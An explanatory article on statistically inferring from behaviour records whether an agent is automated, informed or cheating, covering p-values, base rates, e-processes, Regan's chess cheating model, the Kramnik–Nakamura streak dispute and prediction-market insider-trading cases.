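# Inferring from a Track Record Whether an Agent Is Automated, Informed or Cheating

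## What can a record of behaviour reveal?

A track record is the observable sequence of an agent's choices and results, with their timing and stakes. For a chess player, these are moves and scores; for a trader, orders and profits; for an AI system, its actions and answers on a test. The record doesn't include the agent's thoughts or any hidden device the agent may be using. Chess federations, poker sites, stock exchanges and sports bodies study such records to judge whether an agent is a machine, has information that others lack, or is breaking the rules. Researchers who test AI systems now try to do the same. Often these investigators have little other evidence, because a trader may be known only by a pseudonym and a chess player may be playing online from home.

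### Machine, insider or cheat

Whether an agent is automated, whether it has information that others lack, and whether it is breaking the rules are separate questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others. People who suspect an agent tend to treat them as one question.

On an exchange that admits programs, a trader can be automated without being informed or cheating. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) describes a system close to this, built for Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens and become worthless if it does not. The system monitors the public ledger, which anyone can read, and copies trades by accounts with profitable histories.

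An informed agent acts on relevant information that others in the same activity lack, whether or not the rules allow it. The bettor known as Theo made more than $80 million on the 2024 US election, and Cornerstone Research's *Regulation of Trading in Prediction Markets* treats his work on the polls as legitimate research. He was a human who knew more than other bettors and broke no rule by betting on what he knew.

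A trader can cheat without private information or even an opinion about the event. A wash trader, for example, buys from himself, typically through two accounts, to make the market look busy. Macey and Enriques (2026) explain in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* that many crypto-based prediction markets reward users according to their trading volume, which gives them a reason to fake it.

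### Null models and their rivals

Every method starts from a null model, which describes the records that an honest, unaided and uninformed agent of the same kind would produce. The agent must be of the same kind because even a grandmaster's unaided moves would look improbably good under a null model of club players. For chess, *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) uses a model that gives each possible move in a position a probability. For a prediction market, the price can serve as the null model, since a share that costs 62 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens implies a 62% chance.

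A record that fits the null model badly shows only that some assumption in the model is wrong. The agent may be cheating, but more often the explanation is skill, luck or a habit of picking easy opportunities. People forget the last of these. For example, someone who bets only on heavy favourites will win most bets but may still lose money.

Prediction markets supply a good example. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened two years of Polymarket trading and flagged 210,718 pairings of an account with a market as suspicious. They reported a win rate of 69.9%, more than 60 standard deviations above what random chance would give. Macey and Enriques report a later comparison with the prices that the flagged accounts paid. On that measure the accounts held the winning side 75.03% of the time, and their purchase prices already implied 74.35%. Nearly all of the apparent foresight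 was in the price. (The average does conceal something: the pairings with the highest suspicion scores beat their prices by a wide margin, while those with lower scores did worse than theirs.)

A trader can also be right without having an edge. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a summary of research by Joshua Della Vedova, describes traders who were more accurate than others but no more profitable, because they tended to bet after the price had adjusted to the news.

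### Sixteen wins out of twenty

The basic statistical terms are easiest to learn from a small example. Suppose a bettor wins 16 of 20 bets at even odds, and we want to know whether this person is informed.

The null model here is a bettor with no information, who wins each bet with probability one half. The p-value is the probability, under this model, of a record at least as extreme as the one observed. Twenty such bets can turn out in 1,048,576 equally likely ways, and 6,196 of those contain 16 or more wins, so the p-value for a record of 16 wins is about 0.006.

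A p-value measures how unusual the data would be if only chance were at work. It is not the probability that chance produced the data, so it doesn't follow that the bettor is 99.4% likely to be informed. Confusing the two is common enough that the American Statistical Association formally warned against it in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016).

A z-score expresses the same surprise as the number of standard deviations between a result and its expected value under the null model. Here the expected number of wins is 10 and the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, so 16 wins give a z-score of 6/2.24, or roughly 2.7. Z-scores are useful because, for long records, each value corresponds to a fixed probability on the bell curve. Regan puts the chance of a z-score of 2 or more at about 1 in 44, of 3 or more at about 1 in 741, and of 4 or more at about 1 in 31,574.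 Twenty bets are rather few for this approximation, which gives a probability of 0.004 for 16 or more wins, while the exact count gives 0.006.

So far nothing in the calculation describes an informed bettor. The likelihood ratio does: it is how many times more probable the record is under one explanation than under another. Suppose an informed bettor wins 80% of the time. Then the ratio is

(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47.

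The record is 47 times more probable if the bettor is informed in this sense than if the bettor is guessing. The figure depends on how often an informed bettor is assumed to win, and it drops to 16 if that rate is only 65%.

The probability that our bettor is informed also depends on the base rate, the share of all bettors who are informed. If it is one in 1,000, then 100 of every 100,000 bettors are informed, and about 22 of them will finish with exactly 16 wins. About 462 of the 99,900 guessers will too. Our bettor is one of these 484 people, so the probability that our bettor is informed is about 4.5%. The record has raised that probability 45-fold, but the bettor was still very probably guessing.

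Suppose a betting site flags everyone with 16 wins or more. It will flag about 63 of the 100 informed bettors, along with about 590 guessers, who are false positives. The test's power is the probability that it flags an agent who really is what the investigator is looking for, which here is 63%. If the site raises the threshold to 18 wins, the false positives fall to about 20, but the test flags only 21 informed bettors. Real investigators face the same trade-off without knowing the numbers, since they seldom have enough confirmed cheaters to estimate power.

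The base rate of cheating can matter more than the test. Regan compares two settings for a chess player with a z-score of 4. If 2% of online players cheat, 30,000 players include 600 cheats and produce about one false positive, so the case against the player is very strong. Regan puts the rate in over-the-board play near one in 5,000. A group of 5,000 players there includes about one cheat and has a one-in-six chance of producing a false positive. The odds that the player cheated are then about six to one, which Regan does not consider enough to convict.

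All of this arithmetic assumes that the bets are independent. Twenty bets on one candidate, spread over twenty states, are closer to a single bet. Regan compares this to flood insurance, where a hundred flooded houses would be an astronomical coincidence if they were far apart but could result from an ordinary storm if they were on one street. In Jia and Sun's simulated markets, false positives made up about 0.5% of the accounts identified as skilled when the tests accounted for links between bets on related events, and between 12.5% and 39.4% when they did not. The arithmetic also assumes that the number of bets was fixed in advance. An investigator who checks again after every bet needs a different tool, such as an e-process, a running score whose error guarantee holds however often it is checked.

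### Four kinds of trace

Results that are too good, like the sixteen wins, are the most familiar trace. They help show whether an agent has an advantage, but only when the record is long. An account opened for a single bet has no such record. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) discusses three accounts that, just before a secret American raid in January 2026, bet heavily that the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro would lose power. A test of trading skill by Gómez-Cram and colleagues classed all three as lucky, because it cannot detect skill from one informed trade. Good results are also weak evidence that an agent is automated, since a program can trade badly.

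An agent's choices are better evidence than its results of whether a machine is at work. In chess, an investigator can compare a player's moves with those that a chess program prefers and check whether they agree more often than the null model predicts. The comparison works even for games that the player lost. High agreement can be innocent, because strong players find many of the same moves and some positions offer only one sensible move. Smaller choices are also evidence, and Regan notes that online platforms log clicks, switches between windows and the timing of moves.

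The timing of bets can suggest that someone had inside information about a single event. On 28 February 2026, a Polymarket account called Magamyman began betting on an American strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when prices implied a 17% chance. Mitts and Ofir put its profit at about $553,000. Investigators don't need a long record to spot this kind of timing, but they do need to know when the news became public, which can be hard to establish. Nechepurenko points out that word of an event may travel through Telegram channels or Twitter before the first article that an investigator can find. A trader who reads those channels will seem to have had inside information. Big events also attract newcomers who open an account, place one large bet and never return, as a one-time insider would.

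The remaining trace is dependence between agents, meaning that their choices are more closely correlated than independent decisions would be. It can point to rule-breaking where the rules require agents to act separately. Two accounts that keep trading with each other suggest wash trading, and poker players who never bet hard against one another suggest collusion, or secret coordination between supposed rivals. But a common cause also produces dependence. Magamyman was one of six newly created accounts that together made about $1.2 million on the Iran strike. The accounts might belong to one person, to a group of colleagues, or to strangers who heard the same rumour. A copy-trading program like the one Jia and Sun built also produces dependence, because it copies the trades of the accounts it follows without any agreement between the owners.

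An investigator can combine two traces if they are independent. Regan's formula for two equally weighted z-scores is their sum divided by √2. A chess player who scores 3.5 on the quality of the moves and 3.5 on the log of clicks and timings gets 4.95 overall, which would occur by chance about once in 2.7 million cases. The formula overstates the evidence against the player if both scores rise for the same innocent reason.

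### Advantage and breach of duty

In chess, statistical evidence that a player had help from a computer comes fairly close to establishing guilt, because the rules forbid any such help during a game. Evidence that a trader had better information than their counterparties is further from establishing insider trading, because American law forbids trading on that information only when it breaches a duty of trust or confidence. The same test applies to prediction markets under the rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of derivatives.

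A trading record can suggest that a trader was informed without showing whether he cheated. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), a worker at a financial printing firm handled the documents for five corporate takeovers. The documents left out or disguised the names of the target companies, but he worked them out, bought shares in the targets, and sold them as soon as the bids became public. He made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. A test of timing would have flagged him, but the U.S. Supreme Court threw out his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who had sold him the shares, and merely possessing nonpublic market information did not create one. The Court left open whether he had wronged the bidders, since nobody had put that theory to the jury. It accepted a theory of that kind in another case in 1997, but his trades would look the same under either theory.

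If one bettor wins 80% of the time by studying public documents and another wins 80% of the time by reading an employer's confidential mail, both are equally likely to win sixteen bets out of twenty. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the record does not change the odds of which bettor produced it. Nechepurenko lists people who could all pass the same test of trading skill: a sports bettor who is quick with injury news, a hurricane modeller, a journalist with contacts in an industry, and someone with access to state secrets.

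Timing can sometimes help distinguish a leak from patient research, because the two usually produce different patterns of trades. If an account appears days before a secret military operation, bets on nothing else and then stops trading, patient research is an unlikely explanation. But the trades do not show who owns the account, where the information came from or whether the owner had made any promise about it. Macey and Enriques conclude that trading data alone cannot establish a breach.

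In the first American criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market, prosecutors accuse Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, of using classified information to bet on the operation that captured Maduro. Nechepurenko summarises the trading evidence as thirteen trades in the week before the operation and a profit of about $409,881. To show that Van Dyke had a duty of confidentiality, prosecutors rely on documents rather than his trades. Fisher (2026), in *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet on Nicolás Maduro's ouster*, reports their claim that he had signed agreements not to disclose details of his top-secret operations.

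## How improbable must a record be before it counts as evidence?

No fixed threshold works, because the strength of the evidence depends on how the investigator found the record. A one-in-500 result is some evidence against an account that somebody had already named, but very little against one found by searching through 500 accounts.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. The prosecution had argued that the chance of both children dying naturally was 1 in 73 million. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, recall the case as a warning to anyone who argues from improbability. The figure was wrong because it treated two deaths in one family as independent. But even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Mothers who murder two babies are also extremely rare, and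 the jury needed to know which rare explanation was more probable. An appeal court quashed the convictions in 2003.

The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent as the probability that the accused is innocent given the evidence. Maharaj and colleagues give a simpler example. Nearly all NBA players practise hard, but very few people who practise hard play in the NBA.

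### Looking in many places

An honest player has about one chance in 31,574 of a z-score of 4 or more, so a site that flags every such score will flag about 317 of 10 million honest accounts. It could truthfully cite those odds against each of the 317. If the site raises the threshold to 5, which Regan puts at about 1 in 3.5 million, it will flag about three honest accounts. At 6, or one in a billion, it will probably flag none, but it will also miss any cheat whose advantage is modest or whose record is short.

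Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. The more places people search, the more likely they are to find something striking by chance. The places can be different accounts or different stretches of a single record. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, illustrates this with a coin. The chance of 12 heads in 12 tosses is 1 in 4,096. But when he simulated 10,000 tosses 1,000 times, 69.8% of the simulations contained a run of at least 12 heads.

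People are bad at counting all the places where they would have noticed a surprising pattern. In *Have I Been Cheating at Wordle?*, Regan (2023) describes a five-day stretch in which he solved the daily word puzzle in two guesses on three days and in three guesses on the other two. Multiplying the chances for each day gives odds of about 67,500 to 1 against. But the three two-guess days could have fallen in any of ten orders, which brings the odds down to 6,750 to 1, and he had played 484 games, which contain 480 five-day stretches where this could have happened. His overall rate of two-guess solutions was 5.8%, almost exactly the average for all players. He would also have noticed other patterns, such as three two-guess solutions in a row, and nobody can list all of those after the fact.

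The same problem arises when an investigator adds circumstantial details to a score. Regan discusses a chess player who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29, which an honest player has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching. If ten players a year dress like that, an honest one will produce such a score about once in 200 years. But an investigator with a catalogue of ten equally rare oddities will mistake an honest player for a cheat about once in 20 years.

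### Forty-five and a half points out of 46

In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, drew attention to a run of games by Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US champion. In 46 games on Chess.com with three minutes per player, Nakamura had won 45 and drawn one. Kramnik commented, "I believe that everyone would find this interesting", as *Professor Finds Nakamura's Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It* reports. Most people took this as an accusation of cheating. Kramnik rejected the word, and ChessArena quotes him calling Chess.com's use of it "a clear public disinformation".

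Kramnik published a table in which Nakamura's results over the run corresponded to a rating of 3,627, when his actual rating was about 3,300. Ratings measure playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Converting results into a rating is a poor way to judge a nearly perfect run, because the standard formula gives any perfect score an infinite rating, even a single win against a beginner.

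Chess.com replied in *Regarding Recent Accusations* that it had generated nearly 2,000 fair-play reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. Chess.com had an obvious interest in clearing him, so the outside analyses matter more.

Maharaj and colleagues tried to calculate the probability that Nakamura was innocent. They needed two numbers. For the base rate they took a remark by another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand, that perhaps one online player in 10,000 cheats. For the streak they started from the average gap of 366 rating points between Nakamura and his opponents, which gives him an expected score of 0.8916 per game. Treating that as his chance of winning, the probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is

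46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286.

They then assumed that a cheat would be certain to produce such a streak. On that assumption, the odds of innocence are the prior odds of 10,000 to 1 multiplied by 0.0286, the probability that an innocent player would produce the streak. That gives odds of 286 to 1, or a 99.6% chance that Nakamura was innocent.

That figure comes almost entirely from Anand's remark, which implied a 99.99% chance of innocence before anyone looked at the games, and the streak reduced that chance. Maharaj and colleagues show that the figure drops to 93.5% if one player in 500 cheats. Regan's 2% cheating rate for online play is ten times that rate, though he was not writing about elite players in particular.

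The figure of 0.0286 is also too high. A draw counts as half a point in an expected score, so a player who scores 0.89 per game on average wins fewer than 89% of games. The formula also includes cases where Nakamura lost the one game he did not win, though he drew it. Rosenthal modelled wins and draws separately, game by game, and put the chance of a result this good at 1 in 521. The table below applies the same formula to both estimates.

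| Share of players who cheat | Chance of innocence if the streak's probability is 0.0286 (Maharaj and colleagues) | Chance of innocence if it is 1 in 521 (Rosenthal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | 95% |
| 1 in 500 | 93.5% | 49% |
| 1 in 50 | 58% | 9% |

Reasonable people could choose inputs that make Nakamura either almost certainly innocent or probably guilty, so the formula does not settle whether he cheated. One problem is the assumption that a cheat would certainly score 45.5 out of 46. If only one cheat in ten would do so, the evidence against Nakamura is ten times weaker. The larger problem is that Kramnik did not pick those 46 games at random.

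### Does cherry-picking matter?

Nakamura's defence was that Kramnik had chosen one run out of thousands of games. Maharaj and colleagues reject this defence by appealing to the likelihood principle, a rule of Bayesian statistics. Under this principle, all the evidence in an experiment lies in the probability of the data actually observed, so it doesn't matter why the experimenter stopped collecting.

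They are right about the principle but wrong to apply it here, as Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited* explains. If a coin gives nine heads and then a tail, it makes no difference whether the experimenter planned to toss it ten times or to stop at the first tail, because those plans concern only tosses that never happened. But Nakamura did play the other games. Someone who picks out a run because it looks suspicious, and then tests whether it is suspicious, uses the same data twice. The post allows three remedies: analysing all the games, giving a very good reason why Nakamura would have cheated only in that run, or treating the run as a hypothesis and testing it on other games.

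Kramnik objected that he had pointed to several streaks. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited II* agrees that he had, but does not accept his conclusion. Anyone who tosses a fair coin long enough and keeps only the runs of five or more tails will collect many runs that each look unlikely on their own.

Rosenthal used the first remedy. Chess.com asked him for an independent analysis, for which it did not pay him, and gave him the results of all 57,421 games that Nakamura had played there between January 2014 and July 2024. Nakamura had won 45,409, drawn 4,943 and lost 7,069.

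To find out what an honest player with these ratings would do, Rosenthal fitted a curve to 293,047 games by seven top players. If White has rating A and Black has rating B, White's expected score is

S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B + 18)/381)).

The 18 is the small advantage of moving first. A second curve gave the probability of a draw, and the two together gave the probability of a win. He also checked whether Nakamura's good results came in streaks, by comparing each game's result with its expected score and looking for a correlation between successive games. He found almost none, so he could treat the games as independent after accounting for the ratings.

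Nakamura's longest streak with no losses and at most one draw was 121 games. His opponents in it had an average rating of 1,579, against his 3,016, so the chance of a result that good was about 1 in 8. He had 21 streaks of at least 25 games that each had a probability below 1 in 200. The least likely was a run of 41 games in March 2020, at 1 in 6,943, and the streak that Kramnik had singled out was the eleventh least likely.

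Rosenthal then simulated the whole career 10,000 times, keeping the real opponents and colours but drawing new results from the model. In 45% of these careers, the most improbable streak was at least as improbable as Nakamura's. He compared the second most improbable streaks in the same way, then the third, and so on. The most unusual result was that Nakamura had four streaks with probabilities of 1 in 2,437 or less, which happened in 12.3% of the simulated careers.

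The same correction applies to the Bayesian calculation. It should use the probability of at least one 1-in-521 streak somewhere in 57,421 games, rather than in 46 particular games. That probability is close to 1 if Nakamura is honest and can't exceed 1 if he cheats, so the streak should hardly change anyone's estimate of the odds that he cheated.

Rosenthal reran the analysis to address several objections from Kramnik. He restricted it to three-minute games, then left Nakamura's own games out when fitting the curves, then looked only at 2024. None of these changes made the streaks look suspicious. In the second version, most of Nakamura's leading streaks were less improbable than their counterparts in more than 95% of the simulations, which suggests that the model predicts slightly more streaks than real players produce.

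Kramnik also asked why Magnus Carlsen, who had the higher average rating, had only one streak with a probability below 1 in 200. Carlsen had played 5,104 games on the site, less than a tenth as many as Nakamura. He also chose harder opponents. He outrated them by an average of 242 points, while Nakamura outrated his by 400. About 14% of Nakamura's games were against players rated 2,500 or less, compared with 3.1% of Carlsen's.

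Rosenthal notes that he tested for surprising streaks, not for cheating. Cheating in every game would inflate a player's rating and so make the streaks look normal, while cheating in every other game might produce no long streaks at all. Bayesian Spectacles goes further and doubts that any analysis of the results could provide much evidence, because an honest Nakamura already beats nearly everyone. That seems a little too strong. If cheating raised his score from 89% to 99%, the difference would be clear over thousands of games, provided that his rating came from games known to be honest. His online rating comes from the same games that are in question, so his results over the board, in front of arbiters, are a useful check.

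Nakamura's moves during the streak also look ordinary. In his Wordle post, Regan compared the moves in the 46 games with those of several chess programs, using his model of how players of a given strength choose moves, and got z-scores between 0.6 and 1.7. Kramnik's selection left out the next six games, which Nakamura played against the last opponent in the streak, losing two. Including them lowers the scores to between −0.2 and 0.5. Regan also found that Nakamura had played only 50 to 75 rating points above his usual level, while his opponents had played more than 200 below theirs, so their poor play explains much of the streak.

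Kramnik went on to make public statements about other players, including David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky. In July 2026 the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, banned him for two years over these statements, with the second year suspended. The commission did not rule on whether his statistical method was sound, because he had not fully disclosed it. The Court of Arbitration for Sport set the hearing of his appeal for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

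### Improbable records that did reveal wrongdoing

Rosenthal had reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier case. In 2006, journalists at the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked him whether shopkeepers who sold lottery tickets in Ontario were winning too often (Sasaki, 2025, *Statistical scientist Jeffrey Rosenthal wades into the chess scandal that's making headlines*). These retailers had won roughly 200 major prizes in about seven years. Rosenthal would have expected about 57, even after allowing for retailers buying more tickets than other people, so the total was about 19 standard deviations too high. The affair led to criminal charges, jail terms and the dismissal of the lottery corporation's chief executive.

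This was convincing for several reasons besides the size of the number. The journalists had a reason to suspect retailers as a group before anyone counted their wins, so nobody had searched through hundreds of occupations for the luckiest. The null model was about as reliable as null models get, because a lottery draw involves no skill. The obvious innocent explanation, that retailers bought more tickets than Rosenthal had assumed, would have required them to buy 3.5 times as many. Cheating was also simple, since a clerk could check a customer's winning ticket, say that it had lost, and keep it. Even so, investigators could not tell from the count which retailers had cheated. If 57 wins were expected without any cheating, more than a quarter of the winning retailers may have been honest, so investigators had to examine the claims one by one.

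An online poker scandal began in 2007 when players at Absolute Poker noticed that a few accounts were making reckless bets that kept turning out to be right. A few months later, another began at its sister site UltimateBet, where players became suspicious of an account called NioNio. By pooling their own logs, they found that it had won about $300,000 in roughly 3,000 hands, or $100 a hand. If the big blind (the larger compulsory bet) is $50, that is 200 big blinds per 100 hands, when ten would be an excellent rate for a strong professional. Michael Josem, a player who analysed the logs, put the win rate about ten standard deviations above the average.

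These players had found their suspects by looking for extraordinary winners, as Kramnik did, but their evidence could remain strong even after correcting for the number of accounts searched. On a bell curve, a result ten standard deviations above the mean has about one chance in 10²³. In a search through 10 million honest accounts, the chance of finding such a record would still be only about one in 10¹⁶. Poker winnings don't follow a bell curve that far out, so these figures are not literal estimates, but they could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and the record would still be very improbable for an honest player.

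The players also had evidence other than win rates. After one Absolute Poker tournament, the runner-up asked the site for a record of the hands, and the site sent a file that showed every player's hidden cards and the accounts that had been watching each table. The winner, an account called Potripper, had folded the first two hands. An observer then joined the table, and for about 20 minutes Potripper never folded before the shared cards were dealt, and then folded when an opponent held a pair of kings. Players traced the observer to an account connected with the site itself, and Absolute Poker, which had at first denied everything, admitted that an insider had been able to see the cards. At UltimateBet, an investigation found unauthorised software that revealed players' hidden cards, and the site repaid about $22 million to players. In both cases people used statistics to decide where to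 look, then learned how the cheating worked from the site's own records and software.

### Checking after every bet

These investigators all examined finished records. A betting site usually watches the record grow and wants to act as soon as the evidence is good enough. It therefore checks the record repeatedly, which is another way to find a suspicious pattern by chance.

The bettor from the first section won 16 of 20 bets at even odds. Suppose the site recalculates each bettor's p-value after every bet and flags the bettor the first time it falls to 0.05 or below. It will flag about 10% of pure guessers within 20 bets, compared with about 2% if it tests them only once, after the twentieth bet. If the site keeps checking indefinitely, it will eventually flag practically every guesser, because a long enough run of guesses will include a lucky streak.

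An e-process avoids this. Give the bettor a score of 1 to begin with, multiply it by 1.6 after each win and by 0.4 after each loss. The multipliers come from comparing an informed bettor who wins 80% of the time with a guesser who wins half: 0.8/0.5 is 1.6, and 0.2/0.5 is 0.4. The score is therefore the likelihood ratio so far. For a guesser, the average multiplier is

½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. It is like the bankroll of a gambler who starts with a dollar and plays a fair game without borrowing.

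The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100, however long the game goes on. Suppose every gambler stops on reaching $100. Because the game is fair, their average bankroll cannot rise above the $1 each started with, but it would if more than one in 100 of them held $100. More generally, the chance of ever reaching c dollars is at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the site flags a bettor whose score reaches 100, it will flag at most 1% of guessers, even if it checks after every bet for years.

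Nine straight wins bring the score to about 69 and a tenth to 110, so ten straight wins cross the line. Sixteen wins and four losses bring it to about 47, the likelihood ratio from the first section. That is too low, although the score may have crossed the line earlier if the wins came early. The ordinary p-value for the same record was 0.006, which is below 1%. This test is stricter because it allows the site to check the score at any time, so the site doesn't have to decide at 20 bets. If the bettor wins the next two, the score rises to about 121 and the site can flag the account without breaking the test's rules.

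This e-process is only modestly less powerful than the fixed test. Within 20 bets it flags about 49% of informed bettors and 0.4% of guessers, while the fixed test with a threshold of 16 wins flags 63% and 0.6%. An informed bettor who wins 80% of the time needs about 25 bets on average to reach a score of 100. But the multipliers have to suit the bettor. Someone who wins 65% of the time is also informed, but their score tends to shrink with multipliers of 1.6 and 0.4. Multipliers of 1.3 and 0.7 would eventually flag them. A bad choice of multipliers reduces the test's power but does not increase false positives.

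An e-process does not protect an investigator who chooses where to start it after seeing the results. A score started at the first of Nakamura's 46 games, for example, would climb high without being evidence of cheating. Ville's inequality also applies to each account separately, so a site that monitors 10 million honest accounts with a threshold of 100 could still flag up to 100,000 of them. To keep the chance of even one false flag below 1%, the site would have to raise the threshold to a billion. A bettor who wins 80% of the time would reach that threshold after about 110 bets, and one who wins 65% would reach it after about 450, using multipliers suited to that rate.

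## How is computer assistance detected in chess?

Kramnik based his case against Nakamura on results, but the standard test for cheating in chess is based on moves. Chess programs, called engines, are far stronger than any human. Regan (2023), in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, put the engine Stockfish 16 at a rating of 3,544, when Magnus Carlsen was the only person above 2,800. Someone who secretly receives an engine's moves will play good moves that people of the same rating seldom find. An investigator has to estimate how many of those moves the player would have found without help.

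### Why raw agreement misleads

The obvious measure is the share of a player's moves that match the engine's first choice. This share varies less with skill than most people expect. In *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained* (2025), an article for arbiters, Regan gives expected rates of 39% for a player rated 1,400 and 61% for one rated 2,800. The range is narrow partly because many moves are easy. If one player captures a queen and the other can recapture, beginners and grandmasters make the same move. If a fifth of positions have a forced or obvious best move, as Regan supposes, the rates on the remaining positions run from almost 25% to just over 50%.

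The rate also depends on the kind of game. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979, when no computer could have helped either player. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) reports that Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of his moves, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest. Based on the positions each man faced, Regan's model predicted 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov, so about half of the gap came from the positions. In 2012 the grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched on 69.1% of his moves at the Aeroflot Open but scored only 3.5 points out of 9, so a rule that punished anyone near 70% would have caught him despite his poor result.

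Accusers can also overcount the matches between a suspect's moves and an engine's. An engine's first choice often changes as it searches longer, and someone checking a suspect's games at home may count a match if the engine ranked the suspect's move first at any point. Others start counting only where the matches begin. Regan avoids both errors by running the engine for a fixed amount of search and, by default, counting every move from the ninth to the sixtieth.

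### A probability for every move

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, built the model that FIDE uses. It estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each legal move. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) describes the basic version.

An engine first values each reasonable move in pawns. A value of +0.50 means the player will be ahead by the equivalent of half a pawn. Regan and Haworth left out the first eight turns of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

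The next step is to measure how much worse each move is than the best one. People are less careful about a fifth of a pawn when they are already winning, so the model shrinks differences in lopsided positions. If the best move has value v₀, another move has value v, and neither is negative, the scaled difference is

δ = ln(1 + v₀) − ln(1 + v).

Two numbers then describe the player. The sensitivity, s, measures how well the player distinguishes moves of similar value, and a smaller s means finer judgement. The consistency, c, mainly governs how often the player makes large mistakes, as *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) explains, and a higher c means fewer of them. If p₀ is the probability of the best move, the probability of any other move is

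p = p₀ᵃ, where a = exp((δ/s)ᶜ).

The worse the move, the larger the exponent a, and the smaller its probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines p₀.

A more common model of choice, which economists use for decisions such as how to travel to work, multiplies the best option's probability by some factor to get a worse option's probability. Regan reports that this works in much of machine learning but not in chess, so he raises the best move's probability to a power instead.

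Regan and Haworth estimated sensitivity (s) and consistency (c) from games between players of nearly equal rating. Players rated 2,700 had an s of 0.080 and a c of 0.513, while players rated 2,000 had an s of 0.143 and a c of 0.464. The model's only inputs are the engine's values and the player's numbers. Later versions add a third number, related to how deeply a player thinks. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) says he trained the later model on in-person games from 2010 to 2019.

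### Three candidate moves

Suppose a player has three reasonable moves. Move A keeps an advantage of 0.50 pawns, move B reduces it to 0.30, and move C reduces it to zero. The scaled differences are 0 for A, ln(1.5/1.3) = 0.143 for B, and ln(1.5) = 0.405 for C.

For a player rated 2,000, δ/s for move B is almost exactly 1, so its exponent is e, or 2.72. The exponent for move C is 5.06. We therefore need the value of p₀ that satisfies

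p₀ + p₀^2.72 + p₀^5.06 = 1,

which is about 0.626. The same calculation for a player rated 2,700 gives 0.706.

| Move | Engine value | Scaled difference | Probability, player rated 2,000 | Probability, player rated 2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.50 | 0 | 63% | 71% |
| B | +0.30 | 0.143 | 28% | 26% |
| C | 0.00 | 0.405 | 9% | 3% |

The stronger player finds the best move only slightly more often but makes the serious mistake a third as often, so Regan also measures the size of a player's errors.

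Over many positions, the expected number of matches is the sum of the p₀ values. If the choices are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of p₀(1 − p₀). Suppose that the player rated 2,000 faces 100 positions like this one and chooses the best move 80 times. The expected number is 62.6 and the standard deviation is 4.8, so the z-score is about 3.6. If a player rated 2,700 did the same, the z-score would be 2.1.

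Forced moves don't affect the result of this calculation. If a player has only one legal move, its probability is 1, so it adds one to both the expected and the actual matches and nothing to the standard deviation.

### Frankenstein players

Chess moves are not independent. A player who finds the right plan may match the engine for several moves in a row, so long runs of good moves are more common than the formula implies. Regan corrects for this by reducing the z-score by 10% to 15%. In the example, the z-score falls from 3.6 to between 3.1 and 3.2, and an honest player's chance of doing so well rises from about 1 in 6,000 to between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 900.

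Regan checks that the corrected scores follow the bell curve by testing the model on artificial players, which he calls Frankenstein players. He assembles each one from randomly chosen games by real players of similar rating and calculates a z-score for the set. He has run millions of these trials, mostly with sets of 4, 9 or 16 games.

This is a good check on false positives, because it uses real human moves and doesn't assume that the formula is correct. But it doesn't measure the test's power, since a test could pass this check and still miss nearly every cheat. Mixing games by different people also averages out their peculiarities, whereas a real player who has improved faster than their rating will look too good in every game.

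The COVID-19 pandemic made this problem much worse. Young players kept improving online while their official ratings stayed frozen, so Regan had to estimate their true strength before he could test them. In the hundred-position example, the same 80 matches gave a z-score of 3.6 or 2.1 depending on the player's rating, so the result depends heavily on this estimate.

### Intrinsic performance ratings

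Regan can also use the model in reverse to get a rating from a set of games. He finds the values of s and c that best fit the games and converts them into what he calls an intrinsic performance rating, which measures how well someone played regardless of whether they won.

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, describes the procedure. After fitting s and c, he calculates the average error that a player with those values would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. Using the same positions for everyone makes the ratings comparable. The conversion is

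rating = 3,571 − 15,413 × average error,

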